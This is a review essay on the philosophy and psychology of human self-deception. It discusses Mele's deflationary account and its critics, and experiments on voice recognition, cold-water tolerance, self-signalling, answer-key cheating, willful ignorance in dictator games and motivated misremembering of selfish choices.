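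Thresholds cannot be the whole explanation, because the referees' comments should have left Don far below 60%. Mele therefore adds that the same fears affect how people look for evidence. Don looked for faults in his article when he was afraid of submitting it too early, and for faults in the reports when he was afraid of thinking badly of his work. Mele thinks the fear makes certain questions and evidence more prominent, without Don having to reason that searching this way will help him avoid the mistake he fears.

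William Talbott, another of the commentators, reaches a similar contrast from decision theory, but he thinks that self-deceivers bias their thinking intentionally, even if they are unaware of it. We can put a simplified version of his idea in symbols. Let r be the probability, by Don's lights, that the rejection was unfair. Let a be how much better off he would be for believing this if it is true, and b how much better off he would be for believing it if it is false. The expected benefit of the belief is

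r × a + (1 − r) × b

Talbott's self-deceiver wants to hold the belief whether or not it is true, so a and b are both positive. The total is then positive however small r is, so Don benefits from reading the comments in a biased way. When he was judging whether the article was ready, b was negative because a false belief would have led him to submit bad work. The belief was then worth having only if it was likely enough to be true.

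Mele accepts these preferences for the sake of argument but denies that they show any intention. Someone who badly wants to avoid a false belief will be motivated to find out the truth, and this motive alone can block the bias. We can use a formula to work out which belief would benefit Don without learning whether he was aiming at it.

Bermúdez also describes two people who hold the same belief, want it to be true equally strongly and meet the same contrary evidence, but only one of them changes her mind. Differences in what each would lose by being wrong could explain many such cases, but he thinks even people with the same amount to lose may differ. Some defenders of the deflationary view reply that too many things influence belief for anyone to expect a complete explanation of every case. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. If we work out what Don stood to lose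 from a mistake only after seeing what he came to believe, we can make the explanation fit whatever he believed.

Intentionalists have the same difficulty. Jurjako asks why a desire leads to an intention to believe in one situation and not in another. If the intention arises by chance, it explains nothing. If it comes from a conscious decision, it doesn't resemble ordinary self-deception. Bermúdez (2017), in *Self-deception and Selectivity*, replies that intentions can also come from the way a person sees, or "frames", a situation. A husband may see believing in his wife as an act of trust and loyalty, and so form the intention to believe in her without deliberating. Don might likewise see believing in his article as standing by his work. This avoids Jurjako's dilemma, but Mele's first reply applies again. If Don sees agreement with the referees as a kind of betrayal, that alone could lead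 him to look for their mistakes.

### Whether self-deceivers do anything

Some critics worry that Mele's account makes Don merely a victim of his own wishes, when self-deceivers often seem more active than that. Talbott is struck by how resourcefully they resist the suggestion that they believe something only because they want to. They have good reason to resist, since accepting the suggestion would tend to undermine the belief. Talbott finds it hard to believe that blind processes could produce such ingenuity.

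A deflationary account can still allow for a good deal of activity. Mele distinguishes doing something intentionally from doing it with the intention of deceiving oneself. Don may go through the reports line by line, intending to find mistakes in them. Lynch uses "agentism" for the general view that self-deceivers end up with their belief through their own actions, motivated by a wish, while thinking they are trying to find out the truth. Talbott's observation can fit this view too. Don presumably wants to be a fair judge of his own work, so he may treat evidence of his bias the way he treated the referees' comments.

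Christian Perring's commentary describes somebody who is more deliberate. Sam has been through two bitter divorces when a friend reports seeing Sam's current wife with another man. He shudders, tells himself "I am not going to think about this", turns on the television and drinks a few beers. The evidence doesn't cross his mind again for weeks, and he goes on believing that his wife is faithful. Perring argues that this is intentional self-deception, with no hidden intention and no paradox. Sam certainly knows that he is avoiding the subject, but his aim is a quiet evening, and his false belief survives partly because nobody raises the matter again. It seems better to say that he intentionally did something that kept him deceived. The case of Clifford's shipowner raises the moral question of whether that is enough to make someone responsible for such a belief.

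### Why self-deceivers avoid the evidence

If Ellen believed that she was doing well in biology, she would have no obvious reason to run away from her teacher. Audi argues that Mele leaves out this tension between what self-deceivers sincerely say and what they know, or at least truly believe. In another commentary, Kent Bach says that the truth is "dangerously close at hand" and that self-deceivers must keep pushing it away. A husband who had simply misjudged the evidence and concluded that his wife was faithful could stop thinking about it, but a self-deceived husband can't, because the thought that she is unfaithful keeps coming back.

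Mele answers that suspicion is enough. Rorty invented a cancer specialist, Dr Androvna, who denies that she has cancer but draws up a detailed will and writes unusually effusive letters, as if she were about to depart. According to the encyclopedia, Mele explains that she may believe that she doesn't have cancer and also believe that there is a significant chance that she does. Someone who puts the chance at 30% has good reason to make a will. Similarly, Ellen could be 70% confident that she is doing well and still dread opening the email. This also explains the case of Bach's husband, since a suspicion can keep returning as persistently as a belief.

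Mele does not think that self-deceivers need to feel any tension. He holds that the rejected author is self-deceived even if the author never has any doubts. He thinks this is also true of a bigot who forms his prejudices in the same biased way without inner conflict. This seems right about the author, whose reasoning is equally bad whether or not it makes him uneasy.

Suspicion is a weaker explanation when everything a person does, apart from what she says, fits the unwelcome truth. If Ellen has already arranged to repeat the course and told the college not to expect her in the advanced class, a 30% suspicion that she is failing seems too weak to explain what she has done. Mele can raise the figure towards 50%, and people do take precautions against outcomes they think unlikely. But past a certain point, it is simpler to say that she believes she is failing.

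The psychologists Harold Sackeim and Ruben Gur argue in their commentary that people can hardly turn away from threatening information unless at some level they recognise it as threatening, and that this recognition is close to believing it. Mele replies that evidence can threaten a person who does not think it is the stronger evidence. Don can see that the referees' objections would be damaging if they were correct, and this is enough to make him want to find fault with them, even if he has not concluded that they are correct.

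Mele allows that a person might believe a thing and its opposite at the same time, but he doubts that anyone has found a self-deceiver who does. He closes his article by challenging readers to produce convincing evidence of one. Sackeim and Gur thought they had already produced it, using recordings of people's own voices.

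## The voice and cold-water experiments

People generally dislike hearing recordings of their own voice and sometimes fail to recognise it. Gur and Sackeim (1979), in *Self-Deception: A Concept in Search of a Phenomenon*, suspected that some of these failures were self-deception. They used a demanding definition, in which a self-deceived person holds two contradictory beliefs at once, is unaware of one, and has a motive for being unaware of it.

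In Gur and Sackeim's first experiment, 60 undergraduates listened to fragments of speech and said whose voice they heard, while the researchers measured how well their skin conducted electricity. Sweat raises conductance, so a jump is a sign of arousal, and people tend to show one when they recognise a voice as their own. Students who said that their own voice was somebody else's often showed the jump anyway. The researchers took the spoken answer as evidence of one belief and the jump as evidence of the opposite one. Other measures suggested that the students didn't know they were making mistakes.

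The second experiment, also with 60 undergraduates, examined the motive. Before the voice test, the researchers had some students experience success and others failure. Those who had failed were more likely to miss their own voice, presumably because they were less keen to be reminded of themselves. Those who had succeeded made more mistakes about other people's voices.

### What the skin response shows

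Mele doubts that the skin response is evidence of a belief. The body may react to a familiar sound that is too faint or brief for the person to form any belief about it, even an unconscious one. Sackeim conceded in 1988 that the response doesn't prove belief. But in their later commentary on Mele's article, he and Gur complained that if only people's own reports count as evidence of belief, nobody could test for a belief that people are unaware of. They also pointed out that researchers have for decades used bodily signs to detect lies. Their complaint about method is fair, but a lie detector also registers only arousal, and the examiner has to work out what caused it.

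The psychologists Keith Gibbins and William Douglas found a more specific problem. In *Voice recognition and self-deception* (1985), they report almost exactly the same results when the voice was not the listener's own. Mele adds that these voices belonged to acquaintances. Few people have much reason to hide an acquaintance's voice from themselves, so the mismatch between answer and skin response can evidently occur without self-deception. The students in the original experiment might, without contradiction, have believed that the voice was not theirs and sensed that they knew it from somewhere. Gibbins and Douglas think that the effect of success and failure has other explanations too, though that effect is still the best evidence that a motive was involved.

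To prove their point, Gur and Sackeim would have needed students to act on the hidden belief. If a student denied that the voice was hers but then asked the researchers to erase the tape because it made her sound foolish, her request would be hard to explain unless she believed the voice was hers.

*Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) describes a stroke patient who came closer to this. He seemed unaware of anything to his left. Researchers asked him whether a target was present. When there was none, he searched for a while before saying no. When there was one on the left, he also said no, but much faster, about as fast as he detected targets on the right. It looks as though he stopped searching because he had found the target, even though he said there was none. However, the stroke may explain his denial without any wish on his part, in which case he doesn't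 meet the requirement of a motive.

PsyPost's *Your body exhibits subtle physiological changes when you engage in self-deception* describes a more recent study that again measured skin conductance. People's conductance was low when they told the truth, high when they deceived someone, and in between when they were unsure how well they had really performed. The researchers see the intermediate level as a trace of unconscious deception. But being unsure is itself mildly stressful, so the result doesn't show that these people knew the truth.

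### Good news from cold water

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, looked for self-deception in people's behavior. At a medical facility, 38 undergraduates each held a forearm in circulating cold water until they could no longer bear it. The researchers then told them about an inborn heart condition that shortens life and changes how exercise affects cold tolerance. Some students heard that a healthy heart goes with higher tolerance after exercise, and others that it goes with lower tolerance. They all then rode an exercise bicycle for a minute and put their arms back in the water.

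Most of the students changed how long they kept an arm in the cold water, in whichever direction they had been told meant a healthy heart. Exercise, practice or numbness might alter how long anyone can stand the cold, but would not push the two groups in opposite directions. Changing their time in the water could not improve the students' hearts, so they were in effect cheating on their own diagnosis.

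Most of the students denied trying to change their results. Quattrone and Tversky thought many of them believed they had not tried but also unconsciously believed they had. A sizeable minority admitted trying, and they were pessimistic about the health of their hearts.

Mele accepts that the deniers tried to shift their tolerance and that many of them sincerely denied it, but not that they must have known at some level what they were doing. He argues that their behaviour can be explained just by their desire for a healthy heart and their belief that a certain result would be a sign of one. He compares them to Ann, who goes to law school because she wants her parents' love, but thinks she is going only because she wants to be a lawyer. Her wish can guide her decision without her believing, even unconsciously, that it does. Quattrone and Tversky themselves noticed that the deniers also had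 a reason to think they hadn't cheated, because most people assume they can't control their pain threshold.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that a wish alone can't explain what the students did. Don only had to misread existing evidence, whereas these students manufactured the evidence. They argue that something in each student therefore had to register both how long she would naturally have lasted and how long she needed to last. But there may be a simpler explanation. "I can't bear this any longer" is a vague standard, so a student who hopes to last may just judge the same pain bearable for a few more seconds, without needing to work out when she would otherwise have stopped.

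The experiment would have been more convincing if the deniers had behaved as if they distrusted their results. The researchers could have tested this, for example, by offering everyone a proper heart examination. If the deniers had said the cold-water test reassured them but had been as keen to have the examination as the students who admitted trying, it would have been reasonable to think they knew the test was spoiled.

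Nobody seems to have repeated the cold-water experiment exactly, but *Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, 2010) reports four experiments with a similar design. Participants were told to track dots on a screen as fast as they could. Some were told that speed was a sign of above-average intelligence, and others that it was a sign of below-average intelligence. They shifted their speed in the flattering direction when feedback on their performance was vague, but not when it gave precise values. This supports the simpler explanation of the cold-water result, since people apparently need some room to misdescribe what they are doing.

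Another test would be to study people who want the opposite result. The psychologists Howard Rachlin and Marvin Frankel predict that hypochondriacs, who value the attention that illness brings, would shift their cold tolerance towards the bad diagnosis.

### Self-signalling

The students were self-signalling, which means they acted in a way that gave them good news about themselves but did nothing to make it true. Shoppers may do it too. In a study by Ravi Dhar and Klaus Wertenbroch, people would pay relatively more for a virtuous product, such as apples, when the alternatives included something like cookies. Choosing apples is a sign of self-control when the alternative is cookies, but not when it is organic pasta.

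Quattrone and Tversky found something similar with voting. They gave each of 315 undergraduates one of two theories about which voters decide an election. Under one theory, a student could see her own vote as a sign that like-minded people would vote too. Students who heard that theory were more likely to say they would vote, although a single vote had the same effect on the outcome under both theories.

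Mijović-Prelec and Prelec build on a model of self-signalling that Prelec developed with Ronit Bodner. It applies to characteristics that matter to a person, that she cannot observe by introspection, and that her actions might reveal. Let θ stand for such a characteristic, and let v(θ) be how pleased she would be to discover that she has it. Before acting, she gives each possible θ a probability p(θ). After seeing herself do x, she gives it p(θ | x). The total value of doing x is then

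V(x) = u(x) + λ × [Σ v(θ) p(θ | x) − Σ v(θ) p(θ)]

Here u(x) is how good or bad the action is in itself, given what she is really like. The part in square brackets is the good or bad news that the action brings, and λ is the weight she gives that news.

In a hypothetical example, a student thinks there is a 50% chance that her heart is healthy. Learning that it is healthy would be worth 20 units to her, and learning that it isn't would be worth nothing. Keeping her arm in the cold water for another twenty seconds would cause her 3 units of pain and raise her confidence to 70%, but wouldn't change her heart. The news is worth 0.7 × 20 − 0.5 × 20 = 4 units. If λ is 1, she gains 1 unit overall by keeping her arm in, so she does. If λ is 0.5, the news is worth only 2 units, which is less than the pain, so she takes her arm out.

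### Saying it without believing it

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec apply the model to self-deception by treating a statement as an action that may reveal what a person really thinks. They start from an incident one of them witnessed. At a sherry party, a doctoral student who had produced nothing in about six years announced that she would finish her dissertation within the year. A friend laughed and said she would never finish, and she threw her sherry in his face.

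They distinguish three kinds of belief. Her deep belief drives what she says and does, but she can't directly observe it. Her stated belief is what she says, and her experienced belief is what she feels to be true after she has spoken. She attempts self-deception when her stated belief differs from her deep belief, and she succeeds if she then comes to feel that what she said is true.

Whether she succeeds depends on how she interprets her own words. She may take them at face value, thinking that she wouldn't say she was about to finish unless she believed it, and be reassured. Or she may realise that she says such things to comfort herself, and discount them.

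Mijović-Prelec and Prelec argue that a student who sees through her own announcements may still keep making them, because "I will finish" and "I won't finish" are not equally easy to discount. She learns little from saying that she will finish, since she would say it in any case. But she would fully believe a statement that she won't, since she has no motive to make it unless it is true. So she keeps saying that she will finish, to avoid saying that she won't. This would explain why she was so touchy about it. Mele's account less obviously explains why people get angry when someone questions a belief that they have comfortably talked themselves into, though his point that they may still have suspicions is a partial answer.

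The model's equations could equally describe two people, one who acts and another who judges the first one's motives. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec suggest that the mind contains two such systems. Their proposal also divides the mind, but the judging system has no plans of its own and tries only to be accurate, so it is less like a second person than the inner deceivers that Van Leeuwen and Johnston objected to.

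### Guessing the sex of Korean characters

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec tested the model on 85 Princeton students who couldn't read Korean. In the first phase, the students classified each of 100 Korean characters as more "male-like" or "female-like" and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They earned 2 cents for each classification that agreed with the majority of an earlier group.

In the second phase, the students saw the same characters in a new order. They guessed whether each one would be male or female before it appeared, then classified it after seeing it. Each correct guess and each correct classification earned 2 cents, and the students got no feedback until the end. The top three performers also got a $40 bonus, which was based on classification accuracy for some students and on guessing accuracy for the others.

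Suppose a student guesses "male" and the character looks female. Calling it male will probably cost her 2 cents, and it will not make her guess correct, because the earlier group has already settled the answer. But it lets her think that she guessed right and could still win $40.

Students with the classification bonus changed their first-phase answer on 40% of the trials where their guess had contradicted it, and on 22% of the trials where their guess had agreed with it. For students with the bonus for guessing, the figures were 49% and 16%. If the students were merely inconsistent, the two figures in each group should be about the same. Carelessness can't easily explain the difference between the groups, because careless students would have changed their answers more often whether their guess had agreed or not.

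At the 5% significance level, 53% of the students with the classification bonus showed the bias individually, as did 73% of those with the bonus for guessing. The 30 students with the strongest bias had been the most accurate in the first phase, at 66.2%, but fell to 62.8% in the second. They lost very little money, since 3.4 fewer correct answers in a hundred comes to about 7 cents. For students competing on classifications, the drop in accuracy also reduced their chance of winning the $40.

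Moderately biased students, whose classifications confirmed their guesses 63% of the time, became more confident after a confirmation. The most biased students confirmed 76% of their guesses, which is implausibly high for blind guessing, and their confidence didn't rise after a confirmation. They lost some confidence when they admitted a wrong guess, though this result was only marginally significant. They were quick to confirm, which suggests that they weren't searching the character for male or female features.

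This is what we would expect if the most biased students were discounting their own answers. In the extreme case, a student always confirms her guess, so confirming leaves her at 50% confidence that it was right, while admitting a mistake would take her to zero. If a is what a correct guess is worth to her and c is what a correct classification is worth, she gives up c by confirming and avoids bad news worth λ × a × 0.5. She will therefore confirm a guess she knows to be wrong whenever

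λ > 2c / a

If a and c are equal, λ must be above 2. If the bonus makes a correct guess worth four times as much as a correct classification, a λ of 0.5 is enough.

The experiment is good evidence that people will bend their judgments to get pleasant news, even at a small cost, but weaker evidence that they know those judgments are wrong. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec didn't measure awareness directly, and they can't rule out that some students came to see the characters differently after guessing. Some may also have misunderstood the rules and thought that their own classification decided whether their guess was right. Neither group shows the contradictory beliefs that Gur and Sackeim were looking for. The moderately biased students seem to have believed their answers, but there is no independent sign that they also believed the opposite. The most biased students may have known that their answers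 were wrong, in which case they hardly believed them.

### Arranging an excuse

People can also protect a good opinion of themselves by handicapping themselves before a test. In 1978, the psychologists Steven Berglas and Edward Jones gave some participants easy problems and others impossible ones, and told all of them they had done well. Those with the impossible problems could only suppose they had been lucky. Before a second test, everyone chose between two drugs that supposedly either improved or impaired performance. Men who had worked on the impossible problems were significantly more likely to choose the impairing drug than men given the easy ones.

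Berglas and Jones called this self-handicapping. If the man fails, he can blame the drug, and if he succeeds despite it, he looks even better. A later study by Hobden suggests that he isn't doing it to impress the researchers. Hobden offered people music that supposedly helped or hindered performance, and they handicapped themselves just as often when they thought nobody else would see their choice or score.

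Self-handicapping seems to require two views of oneself. A man who handicaps himself before a test has a good opinion of his ability to protect, but he also thinks he might fail, since otherwise he would need no excuse. He may believe he is able and secretly know he is not, but that doesn't necessarily follow.

But one uncertain belief is enough. Suppose he is 60% confident that he is able. Without the drug, able people pass nine times in ten and others three times in ten. With it, able people pass four times in ten and others once in ten. By Bayes' rule, his confidence should change as follows:

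| | If he passes | If he fails |
|---|---|---|
| Without the drug | 82% | 18% |
| With the drug | 86% | 50% |

Whether he passes or fails, he will think better of himself if he has taken the drug, but the drug also cuts his chance of passing from 66% to 28%. If he reasons correctly, his confidence after the test will average 60% with or without the drug, so he can't expect to think better of himself by taking it. He does avoid the risk of falling to 18%. A man who dreads that more than he would enjoy rising to 82% has a reason to take the drug, even if he doesn't secretly know that he is incompetent. If he fails and blames the drug more than it deserves, his confidence will stay above 50%, and he will have a flattering self-belief.

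## Cheating and selfishness with a good opinion of oneself

Someone who cheats may well succeed, but knowing that he cheated ought to spoil his pride in the result. In *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, Chance, Gino and colleagues (2015) imagine a stock trader who earns exceptional returns by using inside information. If he credits his talent, he will expect equally good returns without inside information, and he will probably be disappointed. Many selfish people like to think they are fair, so knowing how they have acted can be a similar problem for them.

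### Taking credit for the answer key

*Temporal view of the costs and benefits of self-deception* (Chance, Norton and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies designed to produce the trader's mistake (described in National Geographic's *People don’t know when they’re lying to themselves*). In the first, 76 students took a maths test, and half of them had an answer key at the bottom of the page. Everyone then forecast their score on a longer test that would have no key. Students who had seen the answers forecast 81% on average, and the others 72%.

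In the second study, 131 people took a general-knowledge test and then actually sat a second one. Those who had the answer key to the first test scored higher on it and predicted higher scores on the second, but without the key they did no better than the others. In the third study, 78 people could earn up to $20, depending on their second score and how accurately they had predicted it. Those who had the key still predicted too high a score, and earned less as a result. In the fourth study, with 136 people, some received a certificate for scoring above average on the first test. The certificate raised predictions further only among people who had used the key.

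The researchers also asked 36 people to imagine being in the experiment. Those who imagined having the answer key expected a higher score on the first test, so they evidently foresaw using it. They didn't foresee that this would make them expect a higher score on the second test too.

Using the key was not obviously cheating. In the 2015 version, Chance and colleagues deliberately left the instructions vague. People could check their answers as they went, but were also asked to do their own work. When the researchers described the experiment and its results to 65 outsiders, 86% said the people with the key were cheating, dishonest, unethical or something similar. Being able to think "I was only checking" gives participants more room to deceive themselves, as Sloman's dot-tracking experiments would suggest.

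### How long the inflated forecasts last

In the first of the 2015 studies, 71 people took four general-knowledge tests of ten questions each and earned 25 cents for every correct answer. About half had an answer key for Test 1 only. They looked over each later test before predicting their score, so they could see that it had no key. On Test 1, the group with the key scored 7.89 on average, compared with 4.51 for the control group, and 44% of them reported a perfect score, compared with none of the control group.

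On the later tests the two groups did about equally well. Their forecasts were too high by the following number of points:

| | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the key on Test 1 | 1.34 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Never had a key | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

By Test 4, after two honest results, the key group's error was no longer statistically significant. Even at the start, people in this group credited themselves with only about a quarter of what the key had given them. The key had raised their first score by about 3.4 points, but their forecast for Test 2, 6.28, was about 0.8 points higher than the control group's.

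In the second study, with 148 people, the group that had been given an answer key got one again on Test 3. On Test 4, which had no key, their forecasts were 0.47 points too high, and this time the error was significant. Chance and colleagues conclude that another opportunity to cheat had revived the self-deception.

The figures support that conclusion less well than the paper's title suggests. The "revived" error of 0.47 points is almost the same size as the 0.42-point error that had supposedly faded in the first study. The second study had 80 people in its answer-key group instead of 36, which makes an error of that size easier to distinguish from chance. It also had no group that used an answer key once and then took three honest tests, so we can't tell whether the second key revived the inflated forecasts or whether they had never fully faded.

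### How far to trust the data

Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely co-wrote both papers, and researchers have questioned the data in other work by each of them. Both deny falsifying data. In the Many Co-Authors project, people who wrote papers with Gino report whether she helped collect the data. In their entry for the 2015 paper, Ariely, Chance and Norton each answer that she did not, in either study. They don't state there whether anyone still has the raw data. The project is about Gino, so it doesn't cover Ariely's part in the work.

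This is a good reason to give most weight to experiments that other people have run, though none of it is evidence that anyone tampered with the answer-key results.

In *People who cheat on tests accurately predict their performance on future tests*, Undorf, Mah and colleagues ran four such experiments and registered their predictions in advance. People scored higher with the key every time, but they then forecast too high in only one of the three experiments on overall scores. In that experiment, 88 students in classrooms answered the questions Chance had used, and they no longer made the error one test later. Ninety people who answered the same questions online did not make it at all. In the largest experiment, 214 students answered easier questions and tended to forecast too low. Another 102 students estimated their chances on each question separately, and they did not overrate themselves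 after using the key either. Undorf and colleagues pooled their results for overall scores and calculate that the data are about 33 times more likely if there is no overconfidence after cheating than if there is.

That calculation may be too harsh. Everyone in the largest experiment had the key on the same two tests, so there was no comparison group without it. If people tend to underrate themselves on these easier questions, the key could have raised their forecasts without pushing them above their scores.

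Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Negative Feedback on Positive Beliefs in Self-Deception*, did find the effect, in China and with a different task. The 47 students judged which half of a rectangle held more red dots, and some saw hints that gave the answer. For a second test of 50 rectangles without hints, the students who had seen hints predicted they would get 34 right and the others predicted 27, but both groups got about 20. The gap appeared again in a second experiment, but disappeared among students who saw a message saying their first score was low.

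An answer key inflated people's forecasts in three of the five independent experiments on overall scores, and two of those three were small. The effect probably exists, but it isn't dependable, and nobody has worked out when to expect it.

Even if the effect is real, it might not be self-deception. Undorf and colleagues mention research showing that people often expect their next performance to match their last one, even when they have good reason to expect a difference. A student who has just scored eight may start from eight and adjust down too little, without any wish to be clever. There is some evidence that such a wish plays a part. In the first of the 2015 studies, people who scored high on a self-deception questionnaire overrated themselves more after using the key (a correlation of 0.40), but scores on a scale measuring the desire to impress others showed no such relationship. The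 effect of the certificate also suggests a wish to be clever, but both results come from the original team. Chance and colleagues suggest a better test, asking people to forecast the scores of a stranger who had the key. If people overrate the stranger just as much, they are probably not protecting their opinion of themselves.

### Choosing without looking

People can also keep a good opinion of themselves by not finding out what their actions do. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, studied this with a dictator game, in which one person decides how much money two people receive and the other has no say. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, sets out the two versions of the choice:

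| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Interests conflict | $6 for the chooser, $1 for the other | $5 for each |
| Interests agree | $6 for the chooser, $5 for the other | $5 for the chooser, $1 for the other |

The players never learned whom they were paired with, and they played only once. When choosers knew that interests conflicted, 74% picked option B, giving up a dollar so that the other person would get four more.

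Other choosers knew only that the two versions were equally likely. They could click a button to find out which one applied, at no cost, but 44% didn't. Of those who didn't click, 86% chose A, compared with 25% of those who clicked and learned that interests conflicted.

For someone who hasn't looked, option A does no harm on average, because the other person can expect 0.5 × $1 + 0.5 × $5 = $3 from either option. The chooser may as well take the $6. But deciding not to click costs the other person money. Someone who looks and then makes sure the other person gets $5 will earn $5.50 on average. By staying ignorant and taking A, the chooser gains an average of 50 cents and costs the other person $2.

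It would be natural to suppose that the people who didn't click were simply the selfish ones, but the figures suggest otherwise. When everyone knew the payoffs, 26% were selfish. Among people who chose to look, 25% were, so they were hardly more generous than average. Suppose that the two sets of choosers were alike to begin with, and that people who looked behaved as they would have if the payoffs had been in front of them all along. Then we can work out how many of those who didn't look would have been selfish if they had known:

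(0.26 − 0.56 × 0.25) / 0.44 ≈ 0.27

By this estimate, nearly three-quarters of them would have been generous, yet only 14% chose B. The estimate is rough, because deciding to look may itself make people more generous. Still, it fits Dana, Weber and Kuang's conclusion that many people act fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair to themselves or others.

### Why people don't look

Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed the result in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. Their experiment was double-blind, meant to stop even the experimenters from linking choices to people. This makes it less likely that choosers were only worried about what the experimenters would think of them.

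*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments of this kind. It found that 40% of people avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect others, and that altruistic behaviour fell by 15.6 percentage points. The finding that people use ignorance this way is therefore much better supported than the answer-key results.

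But some people ignore the information for reasons other than protecting their self-image. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision*, 22.5% of people ignored it when they were dividing money between themselves and a charity. Nearly as many (20.4%) ignored it when their own money was not at stake and they had to weigh fairness against efficiency. Even with nothing to gain and no such trade-off to make, 13.5% ignored it. Some of these people may have been lazy, incurious or reluctant to make a hard choice.

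Drawing on his work with Weiss, Spiekermann also suggests that some people may think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know that somebody will otherwise lose out. They may be wrong, since a well-meaning person would surely spend a second finding out. But if they sincerely believe it, they are following their own standard and have no guilty knowledge to hide.

### Convenient ideas of fairness

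People might adopt such a standard because it suits them. Spiekermann describes an experiment by the economist James Konow in which pairs of people each stuffed ten envelopes. The experimenters paid one member of each pair more per envelope, and everyone knew that the difference was arbitrary. The better-paid person then divided the pair's total earnings, and on average kept 59%.

Konow next asked the same people to divide the earnings of two strangers who had been in the same positions. They had nothing to gain now, but on average they still gave more to the better-paid stranger. People who had never divided their own earnings split the strangers' money equally. Some people seem to have favoured themselves and, in doing so, come to believe that the better-paid worker deserved more. After Konow set aside choices that didn't fit his theory, 39% of the rest showed this bias. Spiekermann accepts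 that they might instead have identified with the stranger who was in the position they had held.

People can also be conveniently wrong about what others think. In an experiment by Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez, one player could offer to split $10 equally, keep $8 of it, or let a coin toss decide between the two. Most people agreed that the equal split was fair and the $8 split unfair. But 81% of the players making the offer thought the coin toss was fair, compared with 51% of those receiving it. The players making the offer also guessed that 76% of receivers would find it fair.

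Sometimes people only want to look fair to others. Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner asked 701 members of the German public how they would share 1,000 or 3,000 euros with a stranger. When the stranger wouldn't learn which sum it was, 7.6% said they would give exactly 500 out of 3,000, which would look like an equal split of the smaller sum. When the stranger would learn the sum, only 2.6% did. People who hide the larger sum this way know they have it, so they are misleading the stranger rather than themselves.

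### Remembering selfish choices

People who knowingly act selfishly can still misremember what they did. Saucet and Villeval (2019) found that people recalled their selfish choices in dictator games less accurately than their altruistic ones. Inaccurate memories are not necessarily flattering, however, since someone with a vague memory might as easily remember giving less than they did as more.

*Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions* (Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 3,190 people, that tested whether people remember being more generous than they were. Each person made five decisions about what percentage of a sum to give to a stranger. After a few minutes on another task, they were asked to recall how much they had given on average, with a bonus for accuracy. In most of the experiments, the researchers had also asked them beforehand what division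 they considered acceptable.

People who gave less than their own standard required tended to remember giving more than they had. People who met their standard showed no such bias, even when the standard was low and they had given little. The result was the same in the third experiment, where the bonus shrank with every percentage point of error. Of the 143 people in that experiment who had fallen short of their standard, however, only 64 misremembered at all.

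Carlson and colleagues found no sign that people who had given more than their standard required remembered giving less than they did. That error would be expected if people had innocently forgotten what they gave and reasonably guessed that they had done what they usually think right.

The last two experiments tested the motive more directly. One group chose freely how much to give. Each person in another group had to make the same five choices as someone in the first group, and knew that the choices were not their own. The 181 people who had freely given less than their own standards called for remembered being more generous than they were. Their 181 partners, who had the same amounts to remember, showed no significant bias. So the bias can't be explained just by stingy choices being harder to remember correctly.

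Some people in the second group still fell short of their own standards because of the choices they were required to make. Those who said they felt no responsibility for this remembered accurately, while those who felt some responsibility remembered being more generous than they had been. This fits the idea that guilt, or something like it, distorts memory, although the people who felt responsible may have differed in other ways too.

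Carlson and colleagues can't entirely rule out lying, since some people might have given up part of the bonus to look better. But the choices were anonymous, and people who generally like to make a good impression were hardly more likely to exaggerate. Most of those who claimed too much were probably reporting what they remembered.

### Which of these is self-deception

The person who doesn't click has no false belief about the payoffs. If asked what option A would give the other player, he could truthfully say that $5 and $1 were equally likely. Like Burke, who avoids the doctor, he knows that he hasn't found out. This is willful ignorance rather than self-deception in the strict sense, though that leaves open whether it is any better morally.

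His opinion of himself is harder to classify. If he thinks "I would have been fair if I had known", he may well be right, since most people in his position apparently would have been. If he thinks "I care how the other person does", his refusal to click is evidence against this, and he has that evidence whether or not he thinks about it. If he keeps believing it because he wants to be a caring person, he is deceiving himself about his character, though not about the money.

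The test-taker who credits his score to his own ability is more like Don with his referees' reports. He has seen the answer key and can see that the next test lacks one, but he misjudges what that score shows about him. If a wish to be clever causes the mistake, he meets all four of Mele's original conditions. This is the clearest case of self-deception in theory, but it has the weakest data.

Whether misremembering counts as self-deception depends on when the memory goes wrong. Carlson and colleagues suggest that people may pay less attention while making a selfish choice, and so never store it properly. Such a person resembles the one who doesn't click, except that he later fills the gap with something flattering. Alternatively, people may store the choice accurately and then avoid recalling it. They would still have the evidence against their belief in memory, and a wish would keep them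 from using it, which is self-deception on almost any account.

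## How flattering beliefs survive bad feedback

The people who misremembered their generosity did so after only a few minutes, and nobody had told them they were stingy. Many flattering beliefs are tested over longer periods and by clearer evidence, such as exam marks or an annual review at work. Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, gave people feedback on an IQ test and measured what they believed about themselves either immediately or a month later.

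The test consisted of Raven matrices, puzzles in which you pick the piece that completes a pattern. Participants said where they thought they ranked in a group of ten. They then learned whether they had ranked above or below three other members, whom the computer picked at random. Two people with the same rank could therefore get different news, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the news from the effect of ability.

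Suppose a participant thinks all ten ranks are equally likely, so she gives herself a 50% chance of being in the upper half. She then learns that she beat one of the three. If she is really fifth, four people are above her and five below. There are 84 ways to draw three people from nine, and 5 × 6 = 30 of them include one person she beat and two who beat her. For ranks one to five, the number of such draws is 0, 0, 7, 18 and 30, which adds up to 55. For all ten ranks it adds up to 210. Her chance of being in the upper half is now

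55 / 210 ≈ 26%

The other results work the same way:

| Comparisons won | Chance of being in the upper half |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| One | 26% |
| Two | 74% |
| Three | 98% |

Someone who starts out more confident should end up more confident. If she had given herself a 70% chance of being in the upper half, spread evenly over its five ranks, winning only one comparison should lower that to about 45%. Even so, she should no longer think she is probably in the upper half.

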